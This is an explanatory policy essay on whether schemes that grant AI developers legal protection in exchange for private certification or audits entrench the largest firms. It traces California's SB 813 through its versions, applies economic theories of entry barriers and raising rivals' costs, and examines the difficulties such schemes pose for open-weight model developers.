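# Do Bargains That Trade Legal Protection for AI Oversight Entrench the Largest Developers?

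## How legal protection is traded for oversight, and what makes a barrier to entry

In an oversight-for-relief bargain, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer accepts certification, testing or an audit by an outside body in return for legal protection. The protection, or relief, may be immunity from lawsuits, a defense or a favorable presumption in court, or freedom from state rules. Supporters point out that AI changes faster than government agencies can write rules for it. Developers dislike lawsuits, so a promise of protection might persuade them to let faster-moving private experts inspect their work.

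Critics reply that satisfying an inspector costs a small firm about as much as a large one, so only the largest developers can afford the protection, and the bargain entrenches them. Whether they are right depends on exactly what a developer gets in return for accepting oversight, and on what counts as a barrier to entry.

Under tort law, someone hurt by an AI product can sue the developer and collect damages if they prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. California's civil code makes people responsible for harm caused by their failure to take ordinary care, and AI developers have no general exemption. The bargain gives developers who submit to inspection some protection from these lawsuits.

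### Ball's framework

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball (2025) designed such a bargain for frontier developers, the few firms that build the most capable models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored California's bill on the same subject.

Under the scheme, a legislature first empowers the government to authorize as many private oversight bodies as it thinks fit. These bodies compete on cost, technical standards and how they verify compliance, as in what theorists call a regulatory market. A developer then chooses whether to opt in. If it does, a private body checks that it has met a heightened standard of care and certifies it. The certified developer receives conditional protection from tort liability for customers' misuse of its models, and it can lose that protection.

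Suppose a customer uses a model to run a fraud, and the victim sues the developer for building weak safeguards. A certified developer would be shielded from that suit, but the fraudster would have no such protection. The exchange, as Ball describes it, would not cover an injury that the model caused without wrongdoing by any user.

Ball limits the legal protection to tort claims because the scheme aims first at the gravest harms, physical injury and loss of property, and victims of those harms seek redress through tort law. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply as before. Legislators could widen the scheme, but they would have to extend oversight and protection together. If the private bodies also checked for algorithmic bias, certified developers would also receive protection from the corresponding civil rights claims.

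Ball wants such a regime to encourage developers to check training data for security vulnerabilities, harden models against users who try to get around their safeguards, monitor for illicit requests, and give models to the government for testing before release. Ball notes that most of these tasks take technical research and a share of a limited computing budget. The auditor's fee may therefore be the smaller part of what certification costs a developer.

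Ball would also apply the regime to firms rather than individual models. A rule that applies above a fixed level of model capability or size covers more developers as the technology advances, and Ball expected it to reach smaller firms that might be unable to comply. A regime for frontier firms avoids that. It is also aimed at the largest developers from the outset, and a firm that dislikes the terms can stay out and remain subject to ordinary liability.

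### SB 813, from shield to evidence

California State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote a similar bargain into SB 813 and over the next year and a half removed most of it. The bill began in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep client records. McNerney replaced that text on March 26, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

Under the March text, the state attorney general would designate private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) for renewable three-year terms. An applicant would have to submit a plan for auditing models and for handling specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models that act autonomously. The attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not modify it. An MRO could withdraw a certificate from a product that fell short, and the attorney general could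 revoke an MRO's designation if, for example, a product it had certified caused significant harm.

The relief was an affirmative defense, a fact that defeats a claim once the defendant proves it, even if the defendant did what the plaintiff alleges. Under the March text, a defendant sued for personal injury or property damage had only to show that the AI product held an MRO's certificate when the injury happened. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

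Legislative staff called this "near total immunity", far more than a defense, in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the April 29 hearing. In their example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on public streets anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer, because neither had intended the death. So the March text went well beyond Ball's proposal by covering harms that involved no misuse by a customer and by protecting the businesses and people who used a certified product as well as the developer.

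The bill's findings, the preamble in which legislators state their reasons, promised "tailored pathways" for both established and emerging developers and declared that compliance "confers a strong market advantage". McNerney meant that advantage as an attraction, but it also puts firms without a certificate at a disadvantage, which is the source of the worry about entrenchment.

McNerney agreed at the April hearing to weaken the relief, and the committee passed the bill 10–0. The amended text of May 1, 2025 replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The presumption covered only developers, so businesses that used a certified product lost their protection. The amendments also specified that MROs would certify particular models and applications. The March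 text did not make clear whether they would certify products, companies or both.

The presumption may not have protected developers much. In an ordinary negligence suit, the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. Under the May text, a plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, and a plaintiff with any real case would have some. The certificate would mainly have helped developers defeat weak claims, and perhaps negotiate settlements.

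Nobody found out, because the bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that month. McNerney revived it on January 5, 2026, without the presumption. The new text had a state commission on AI standards and safety designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), the new name for MROs. IVOs would still certify products and withdraw certificates, but a certificate no longer had any stated effect in a lawsuit. The official digest of this text, reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026), lists the commission, its duties and its fees, but no legal protection. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 on January 27.

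The last changes came in the Assembly. By June the commission's job was to write two tiers of voluntary standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for products that went well beyond it. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 1 hearing, includes an amendment on lawsuits over harm from AI systems. It makes the fact that a system went through an audit under the standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". In August McNerney dropped the commission and the two tiers but kept the sentence about audits, with small changes.

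Both houses approved the final text on August 30, 2026, the Assembly by 67 to 6 and the Senate by 37 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, along with a companion bill, AB 1405, which CIO Dive says creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, and the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

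That law keeps very little of the bargain. A developer may show a jury its audit, but the Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group that opposed the first version, pointed out in April 2025 that courts could already consider compliance with a sound standard. The clause may also hurt developers who skip the audit, because a plaintiff can ask why they did. One trade association warned that voluntary audits could become a de facto expectation for that reason.

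Descriptions of SB 813 disagree about all this, mostly because they cover different versions of the bill. Pillsbury, a law firm, described the March 2025 text as offering a "certification shield" and a legal safe harbor. The Judiciary Committee's staff called the same provision immunity. Accounts of a presumption fit only the May 2025 text, but later official papers still mentioned it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), written for the January vote, repeats an old estimate of what the presumption would cost the courts, although McNerney had deleted the presumption three weeks earlier. The analysis for the final vote in August contains the same passage.

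### The kinds of relief in order of strength

The versions of SB 813 supply an example of almost every kind of relief that a court can apply. From strongest to weakest:

| Kind of relief | What becomes of an injured person's claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | It fails, however careless the developer was | Legislative staff's description of SB 813 in March 2025 |
| Affirmative defense | It fails if the developer proves the stated fact | SB 813's own wording in March 2025 |
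| Rebuttable presumption | It starts at a disadvantage that contrary evidence can remove | SB 813, May 2025 |
| Weight as evidence | It proceeds, and the court considers the audit with everything else | SB 813 as signed |
| None | It proceeds as before | SB 813, January 2026 |

The difference between the first two rows depends on how hard the required fact is to prove. A plaintiff would have much to dispute if the developer had to prove careful conduct, but almost nothing if the developer needed only a valid certificate, which is why the committee's staff used the stronger word.

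A safe harbor is any rule that shields a firm from liability if the firm meets stated conditions. The protection can be strong or weak, and one common form is an affirmative defense. A safe harbor's value also depends on its scope. Ball's safe harbor is strong where it applies, but it covers only misuse by customers. A presumption that covered every injury an AI product might cause could be worth more to a developer than immunity from a kind of suit that nobody brings.

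Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter, has no fixed place in the table because two bills that both "preempt state AI law" can give developers very different amounts of relief. It acts on the law itself, not on a particular case. If Congress displaced state tort law for AI without replacing it, injured people would have no claim to bring, and developers would have the equivalent of immunity. If Congress displaced only state statutes written for AI, developers would escape some audits and reporting duties but could still be sued for carelessness.

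### Schemes that developers join and schemes that bind them

Ball's framework and every version of SB 813 that offered relief were opt-in, so a developer could weigh the cost of certification against the value of the protection and decline. Legislators can also require oversight, and the Assembly committee's analysis describes two such measures. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which obliges frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 that would require large frontier developers to retain a federally licensed IVO twice a year.

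A mandate alone requires developers to undergo an audit whether or not they get anything in return. It becomes a bargain when legislators attach legal relief, most naturally preemption, in which developers accept a federal audit and states lose the power to impose their own rules. The industry and Congress make this trade before the law passes, and no single developer can accept or refuse it afterward.

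Mandates and opt-in schemes can harm a small firm in different ways. A mandate that covers the firm forces it to comply or leave the market. Under an opt-in scheme it can decline and keep operating, so any harm comes from competing with rivals that have shed a legal risk it still carries. The size of that harm depends on how much protection a certificate gives. Lacking one is a serious handicap if it brings near-immunity, and customers or insurers may insist on it, but lacking one matters little if it is just another exhibit at trial. For that reason, the March 2025 version of SB 813 would have been a good test of whether these bargains entrench anyone, but the signed version is a poor one.

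### Two meanings of "barrier to entry"

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, in this case one of the largest AI developers. A compliance cost is fixed if meeting a rule costs a small firm as much as a large one. If preparing for an audit takes ten engineers six months at any firm, a start-up has to pay them from far less revenue. Few audits have entirely fixed costs, since a company with forty products has more to inspect than a company with one, but part of the cost is nearly always fixed.

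Whether a fixed cost that every firm pays is a barrier to entry depends on whose definition one uses. In 1956, Joe Bain defined a barrier as anything that lets incumbents earn above-normal profits for years without attracting new firms. Normal profit is the return just sufficient to keep investors' money in the business. Bain thought large-scale production could be such a barrier. In 1968, George Stigler proposed a narrower definition, under which a barrier is a cost that entrants must bear and incumbents do not, or did not, bear.

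Suppose the law requires every developer to hold a certificate that costs $5 million a year. An incumbent that makes $100 million a year above normal profit before paying for certification makes $95 million after. A start-up expects to make $4 million a year above normal profit before certification, so it would enter if there were no requirement. The certificate would leave it $1 million a year short of normal profit, so it stays out and the incumbent keeps its $95 million. The certificate is a barrier to entry on Bain's definition, but it is not one on Stigler's, because the incumbent pays the same $5 million. Stigler would class it with computer chips and salaries, as a cost of doing business for every developer.

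Small changes to the rule can make it a barrier on Stigler's definition too. Legislators might exempt models already on the market, so that only newcomers need the certificate. Or the certifying body might base its standard on one large developer's existing procedures, so that only its competitors have to change theirs. A developer that grew large before certification existed also never had to pay the fee as a start-up, and can now pay it out of ample revenue. Read strictly, Stigler's test does not count this as a barrier as long as the developer and a new start-up face the same fee from now on, though that distinction may matter little to a founder trying to raise money.

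If certification is optional, the start-up can decline the certificate, keep its $4 million and risk being sued. It still enters if it expects lawsuits to cost $1 million a year, but stays out if it expects them to cost $6 million, because then neither course pays. The lawsuits would have kept it out even without a certification scheme, so the scheme has not excluded it. But the scheme can lower the incumbent's costs. A certified incumbent with no lawsuits to budget for could cut its prices and take away the customers on whom the start-up's $4 million depended. The start-up would then be excluded by the incumbent's legal relief, and the fee would matter because it determines who gets that relief.

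So two people can agree on every fact about a certification scheme and still disagree about whether it raises a barrier to entry. Bain's definition is more useful in a dispute about entrenchment because it concerns the outcome critics fear, which is large developers earning high profits with no new rivals. Stigler's helps identify rules that treat newcomers worse than incumbents. Neither definition settles whether a rule is good, since a safety requirement may benefit the public by keeping out firms that would have cut corners.

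Regulatory capture, a separate charge, means that regulation has come to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Stigler was also influential here, arguing in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture concerns whom a rule serves rather than its effect on entry, so a captured rule may not keep new firms out. The Judiciary Committee's staff feared that MROs competing for clients would lower their standards to win business. That would be capture of a kind, but a start-up could easily get a cheap and lenient certificate. Incumbents who wanted to keep rivals out would prefer a demanding standard that they already met.

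The text that Newsom signed offers some protection against the first danger. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses market rates, but it may not accept payment that depends on the result. The text offers less protection against the second. The agency's working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency consults start-ups "as appropriate". The commission that McNerney proposed in June 2026 would have reserved one seat for a business with fewer than 100 workers, but the commission was dropped in August.

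## The argument that fixed compliance costs favor large developers

Critics of bargains that trade legal protection for AI oversight point to the fixed costs of compliance, such as learning the standard, writing the safety documents and answering the auditor's questions. They argue that these costs lead small firms to close or sell to larger ones, and some add that the largest developers want this to happen.

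### From a fixed cost to fewer rivals

Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed part of certification costs is $10 million a year. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 20% of its revenue on it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would spend about 0.015%, based on its annualized revenue of $65 billion in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

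The start-up cannot raise its prices by 20% while a competitor for the same customers barely raises its own. If it made a profit of $7 million a year before certification, it now loses $3 million a year. Investors who expect this will not fund similar start-ups.

The founders can also sell to a large developer. A buyer that already has compliance staff might certify one more product for an extra $1 million, so a business that loses $3 million a year on its own would earn $6 million a year inside the larger firm. Both sides gain, but customers have one fewer independent supplier. The large developers then face less competition and can charge more, which gives them a reason to support the next rule that raises everyone's fixed costs.

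These figures assume that certification is compulsory. If it is voluntary, as in Ball's scheme, a developer's choice depends on its legal risk, which tends to grow with sales because more customers mean more possible plaintiffs. If lawsuits cost every developer 1% of revenue and a certificate removed that cost, the large developer would pay $10 million to save $650 million. The start-up would save only $500,000 for the same price, so it would decline.

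On these numbers, certification pays only for developers with more than $1 billion in revenue, so the critics are right that only large firms would get the protection. But the start-up's disadvantage falls from 20% of revenue to about 1%, which is the cost its certified rivals no longer bear. It would rise back toward 20% if big customers or insurers refused to deal with uncertified developers.

### Three conditions

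The argument holds only if most of the compliance cost is fixed, the entrant has to bear it, and it is large compared with the other costs of entering the market.

Much of the testing that Ball wants grows with the number and capability of a developer's models, so its cost is not fixed. If certification cost every developer 0.1% of revenue, the start-up would pay $50,000 and the large developer $65 million, and the argument would fail. It also fails for an entrant that legislators exempt or that can safely decline a voluntary certificate.

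A start-up that can raise money for the other costs of entry, such as chips, can usually also fund an audit. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million and projected that it would reach $1 billion by 2027. An extra $10 million is 10% of the first figure and 1% of the second. Start-ups that don't train models on that scale can also be well funded. Lovable, which sells an AI tool for building software, raised $400 million in a single round in 2026.

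Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. He concedes that big chains probably find San Francisco's rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but notes that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The rules presumably cost a restaurant little compared with its rent and wages.

A frontier developer may be unable to avoid certification, but the price would be small next to its other expenses. Ten-person firms may never need a certificate, though they could not pay $10 million for one. The argument is therefore most convincing for developers in between, which are ambitious enough to need certification but small enough that the price would be a serious burden.

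### Why an industry might seek regulation

Critics who say that large developers want more rules usually cite the economist George Stigler, although his narrow definition of a barrier to entry would exclude most of these compliance costs. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler asked why the oil industry wanted the US government to limit oil imports rather than give it cash. The limits cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash.

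Stigler argued that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business to collect it, while controls on entry or output keep the benefit for firms already there. He proposed a general rule that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Industries can succeed at this because voters cannot decide each issue separately. He thought a direct and informed vote would have rejected the oil quotas.

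The AI critics tend to miss how this reasoning applies to oversight-for-relief bargains. Legal protection for every AI developer would resemble the cash subsidy, since newcomers would benefit too. Stigler allowed that an industry might still want a subsidy if it could find an acceptable way to limit who received it. Requiring an expensive certificate would limit which developers received legal protection. Incumbents who worried more about newcomers than about inspectors might then prefer protection that required inspection over protection for everyone.

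Stigler's evidence is less helpful to the critics, because his airline and trucking examples show officials turning newcomers away or handicapping a rival technology, not setting a costly standard and admitting everyone who met it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, he wrote, had not let a single new major airline start since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies fell for decades while the freight they carried grew immensely. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

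Sam Peltzman, a later economist, makes an argument closer to the fixed-cost one. According to the summary in Conversable Economist (2022), he argues that even rules that improve health or safety on balance can reduce competition, because established firms handle the financial and administrative costs far better than small innovators. On that view, a certification standard could be worth having and still favor incumbents.

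Stigler also thought that politics gives small firms more influence than the market does. The smallest oil refiners, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, compared with 3.8% for the largest. Small AI developers might win similar favors. Industries have also opposed new regulation too often for Stigler's theory to explain where regulation comes from (ProMarket, 2021). A large developer's support for a rule therefore needs to be investigated case by case, rather than judged by Stigler's theory alone.

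### Why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a firm can profit from regulation that burdens every firm, including itself. They compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs does not have to lose money first, and it can profit even if the rivals survive. They also suggested that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to a dominant firm.

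Their model has one large, low-cost firm that sets the price and a fringe of small firms that each sell as much as is worthwhile at that price. If a rule raises the small firms' cost of supplying one more unit, they sell less. Customers turn to the large firm, which can then sell the same amount as before at a higher price. It profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

How far the price rises depends on the large firm's share of the market (s), the percentage by which small firms expand supply when the price rises 1% (e), and the percentage by which customers cut back (d). With the large firm's output held steady, the price rises by this fraction of the small firms' extra unit cost:

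(1 − s)e / [(1 − s)e + d]

If a large firm has 60% of the market, e is 1 and d is 0.5, the fraction is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A rule that adds $1 to the small firms' unit cost then raises the price by 44 cents, so the large firm gains if the rule adds less than 44 cents to its own unit cost. The gain shrinks if customers can easily do without the product, and disappears if any price rise would drive them all away.

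Salop and Scheffman mention a case in which dominant mining firms agreed to an industry-wide wage contract. The contract raised wages at every firm, but it hurt the smaller firms more because they relied more on labor.

A certificate with a flat annual fee does not quite fit this model. The fee is the same whether a developer serves a thousand customers or a million, so it gives a small firm no reason to sell less. It affects the price only if it drives some firms out or stops others from entering. Hviid and Olczak (2015) worked out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* when that would benefit the remaining firms, and named regulation as one way to cause it.

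Suppose a market supports three developers. Each makes $90 million a year before fixed costs and pays $60 million in fixed costs, which leaves $30 million. With only two developers, each would make $160 million before fixed costs, because each would have more customers and face less competition. A rule then adds $30 million a year to each developer's fixed costs. All three would only break even, so one leaves. The remaining two are each left with $70 million, more than double what they had before, even though each pays the full cost of the rule.

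Hviid and Olczak show that a firm can exclude a rival by supporting a rule that raises fixed costs, even if its own fixed costs rise more than the rival's, and even if it is less efficient than the rival. To succeed, the firm must convince its rivals that it will stay in the market. Hviid and Olczak argue that its support for the rule does this, because a firm that planned to leave would have no reason to make staying more expensive.

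But the strategy works only if certification costs enough to make a rival leave the market or stay out of it. If the rule had added $10 million in costs instead of $30 million, all three developers would have stayed, and each would have been $10 million poorer.

### The argument in the dispute over AI

The dispute intensified in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on the *All-In* podcast. Baker said that people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker took the alleged remark as evidence that Anthropic wanted to decide with the US government who could use the most powerful AI.

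David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's AI czar, accused Amodei of pursuing "regulatory capture". By Kahn's account, Sacks charged that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors. Sacks called any AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with waiting in line. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and said the delays would handicap the United States against China.

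Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, had made the cost argument more directly that July in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He wrote that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complicated compliance program. He did not estimate either cost.

Sacks and Miller objected to compulsory testing and government approval, so their complaints apply better to a federal mandate that Congress pairs with preemption than to a bargain that developers can decline.

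The more academic versions of the argument tend to be broader. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors light regulation, told a House subcommittee that overregulation was the main threat to a vibrant AI market. In his testimony, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson, 2025), he cites Stigler on incumbents' political influence and adds that legal, administrative and technical costs weigh most on small and new firms. He also reports that 11 developers produced models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, which partly undercuts the worry because it suggests that several firms can afford large compliance costs.

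In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson describes how a standard might come to favor incumbents. He argues that legislators know little about new technology and have to ask the companies that build it, which recommend their own procedures as best practice. Competitors with different systems or less money then struggle to comply. He cites the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, a law on personal data that large firms lobbied to shape and could more easily afford to follow.

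Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to general law, including ordinary lawsuits over harm. Anyone who wants to keep the relief and drop the oversight therefore cannot easily cite him for support, because a bargain that shields certified developers from tort claims would remove, for those developers, the law he relies on.

### Claims about effects and claims about motives

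Sacks's accusation combines a claim about what regulation would do with a claim about why Anthropic supports it. Either could be true without the other. Amodei could, for example, sincerely fear AI and still propose rules that ruin his smaller competitors. Miller moves between the two claims, setting Amodei's motives aside at one point and later accusing him of building a moat around his business. Dickinson's argument needs only the claim about regulation's effects. He says his account of the California privacy law does not imply that anyone acted in bad faith, since it is natural for companies to argue for rules they can tolerate and for legislators to listen.

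Compliance costs and the number of new firms are evidence about effects, but motives are harder to establish. A large developer that supports an expensive rule might be worried about safety, or might be doing what Hviid and Olczak describe, or both. The specific provisions it requests are better evidence of its motives than its general support for the rule. A firm bent on excluding small rivals would have little reason to seek exemptions for them, and Amodei says that Anthropic has favored such exemptions. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he also argues that the cost of computing, rather than regulation, concentrates power in AI.

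Those who accuse AI developers of seeking regulatory capture have interests too. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia criticized Amodei's position as "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", according to Fortune (2025). At the time, Anthropic supported export controls, which limit where Nvidia can sell its chips. Nvidia could still be right, but its claims about Anthropic's motives should get about as much weight as Anthropic's own.

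### The advantage of having applied before

*Certified Safe* identifies an advantage that large developers would have even if none of them lobbied and certification were free. The proposal borrows from how the Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. A developer planning a very large training run would need permission to begin. It would then agree with the regulator on a list of safety requirements and show that the model met them before releasing it.

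*Certified Safe* observes that under approval systems of this kind, firms that bring many products to the regulator are likely to wait less and need less evidence. The regulator learns which firms are reliable and keeps what it learned from their earlier products, so it can reasonably ask fewer questions of a firm on its fifth application than of a first-time applicant, who has to answer all of them.

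Some of the proposal's suggestions could widen this gap. It would allow lighter requirements for less risky models, and would judge risk partly by the developer's history. It also suggests that the regulator might get automated tests from the developers it trusts most, so a newcomer could have to take a test that a competitor wrote.

A longer wait also does more damage to a firm with nothing else to sell. Suppose approval takes three months for an established developer and nine for a start-up that spends $4 million a month. The established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits. The extra six months cost the start-up $24 million before it earns anything, more than twice the $10 million fee in the earlier example. Sacks's complaint about queues is more persuasive when it is about this unequal effect than about delay in general, because a start-up could run out of money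 during a wait that would only inconvenience an incumbent.

Scholars differ on how serious the problem is. Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that approval regulation may "concentrate development amongst large organizations". *Certified Safe* quotes them but calls the burden on small and new firms a "shallow" challenge. It predicts that few small firms will train models large enough to need approval, and proposes helping those that do with subsidies and closer attention from the regulator. Approval may also get faster for everyone with practice. The Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022.

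That rating seems too optimistic. A subsidy can cover a newcomer's fee, and even the wages it pays while it waits, but not give it a record of past approvals. Closer attention from the regulator might make up some of the difference. Private certifiers would have much the same reason as a government agency to go easier on returning clients, because an auditor who inspected a developer's last model already knows how its systems work.

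## The objection from developers of open-weight models

A subsidy or a rich investor could help a small firm pay for certification, but neither would solve the problem facing developers of open-weight models. Once a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are public, anyone can download, run and modify the model, so the developer no longer has the control that some conditions of certification assume.

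Large companies have this problem too. In July 2026, Meta, Microsoft and IBM joined much smaller developers, such as Arcee AI, in signing NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in defense of open models. The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Microsoft could easily afford the $10 million certificate in the earlier examples, but it could not recall released weights from everyone who had copied them.

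A bargain that demanded such control would favor closed developers, which keep their weights private, over open developers of every size. It would also affect small firms indirectly. The letter's signatories point out that start-ups and universities can build on open models instead of training their own from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. If customers or insurers insisted on certified models, those start-ups would have to buy from closed developers, which include the largest incumbents.

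### Five conditions that assume control

Monitoring is the clearest case. A closed developer can look for illicit requests because every request passes through its servers, but an open-weight developer cannot see requests made to downloaded copies of its model. It can monitor the copy it hosts itself, but a fraudster would use another. Ball concedes in a footnote that monitoring is "often, though not always, infeasible" for open developers. He adds that they cannot guarantee his other safeguards either, because people who have the weights can remove those safeguards, frequently with very little computing. He calls the resolution of this problem "unclear".

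That is an awkward gap in his scheme. Protection from lawsuits over misuse should appeal most to open developers, because they cannot see or stop it, but they would also have the most trouble earning the certificate.

Open models are also hard to withdraw. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can switch it off the same day. The developer of an open model can delete its own copy, ask hosting sites to do the same and publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), supporters of open models regard this permanence as an advantage because no single company can decide who uses the models or how.

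Even a government order to suspend a model would reach only some copies. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who had circulated the draft Great American AI Act in June, introduced another bill a month later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, and later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. A hospital that had already downloaded the model and ran it independently could therefore keep using it.

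Legislators can deal with the third condition, securing the weights against theft, through careful drafting. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to describe how they protect "nonpublic model weights", which exempts published weights. A private certifier that adopted a closed developer's security rules could instead fail every open model because its weights are public. The exemption makes sense for harmless models, but it also covers dangerous ones, whose weights would-be thieves can simply download.

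An open-weight developer could technically meet the fourth condition, incident reporting. The bill would require it to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one had occurred, and would fine it up to $1 million for each day of violation. The developer would not break the rule by failing to report incidents it had no way of knowing about. The government would therefore learn of fewer incidents involving open models, though the bill would also let members of the public file reports, which might partly make up for this.

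The fifth condition is that developers answer for modified copies of their models. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, certifiers had to specify which updates would require a new certificate, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The developer of a closed model makes every update itself and can submit each one for inspection, but open models are also updated by strangers, whose versions the original developer may never learn about.

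### Revoking the certificate of a downloaded model

The defense in the March 2025 text depended on the certificate's status at the time of the injury, not at release, so revoking the certificate would also affect copies users had already downloaded.

Suppose two developers get similar models certified in January. One sells access through its own servers, and the other publishes its weights, which users download onto 20,000 machines. In June the certifier finds that users can trick both models into planning attacks on hospital networks, and it withdraws both certificates. The closed developer shuts its model down that afternoon. It keeps its legal defense for earlier injuries, and the model can cause no new ones.

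In August a criminal uses a copy of the open model, downloaded in February, to attack a hospital. The model was certified in February, but the certification has since been revoked, so the developer can no longer use it as a defense. The developer might still win the lawsuit under ordinary negligence law, but it remains exposed to such lawsuits for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Businesses that run the model would lose the defense too, perhaps without hearing about the revocation.

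Lawmakers could instead let the developer keep its defense for every copy that users downloaded while the certificate was valid. The hospital would then recover nothing from the developer, even though the certifier had known about the flaw for two months, and the developer would have less reason to warn anyone. A better compromise might preserve the defense only if the developer promptly published a warning and a corrected version. The defense would then depend on what the developer can still do after release, though this would not stop the attack in August.

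Certifiers might also have good reason to charge open developers more, or turn them away, because they could lose their own licenses. The FRONTIER Act would revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Once weights are published, there may be no adequate correction to recommend for the copies already in circulation.

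### Who is responsible after fine-tuning

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Counting all of this training stops a developer from escaping the threshold by splitting the training into stages. If a developer used 0.8 × 10^26 operations for the first run and 0.3 × 10^26 for later training, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold.

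The outcome is less clear when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. Suppose a large company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a ten-person start-up fine-tunes it with 10^21, or one 200,000th as many. If the start-up has to count the original training run, its version is a frontier model and the start-up may be a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a report on the model's risks before releasing its version, and meet the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. These two duties apply to frontier developers of any size, although the bill reserves heavier duties, such as outside audits, for those with large revenues and budgets.

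If the start-up counts only the computing it used itself, it falls short of the threshold by a factor of 100,000 and has no obligations under the bill. The bill's wording allows either reading. The first could discourage small firms from adapting the best open models, and the second could leave nobody responsible for a version whose safeguards the start-up had removed. The Commerce Department might settle the matter when it writes criteria for which modifications count as substantial.

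Releasing weights can be a substantial modification under the bill, if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A company that had been selling access to a frontier model would then have to publish a new report when it released the weights. An open developer can meet this requirement, unlike a requirement to monitor or withdraw the model, because the work comes before or at release.

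The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places lighter duties on providers that release their models openly. A provider does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, or information for companies that build on its model, if it releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

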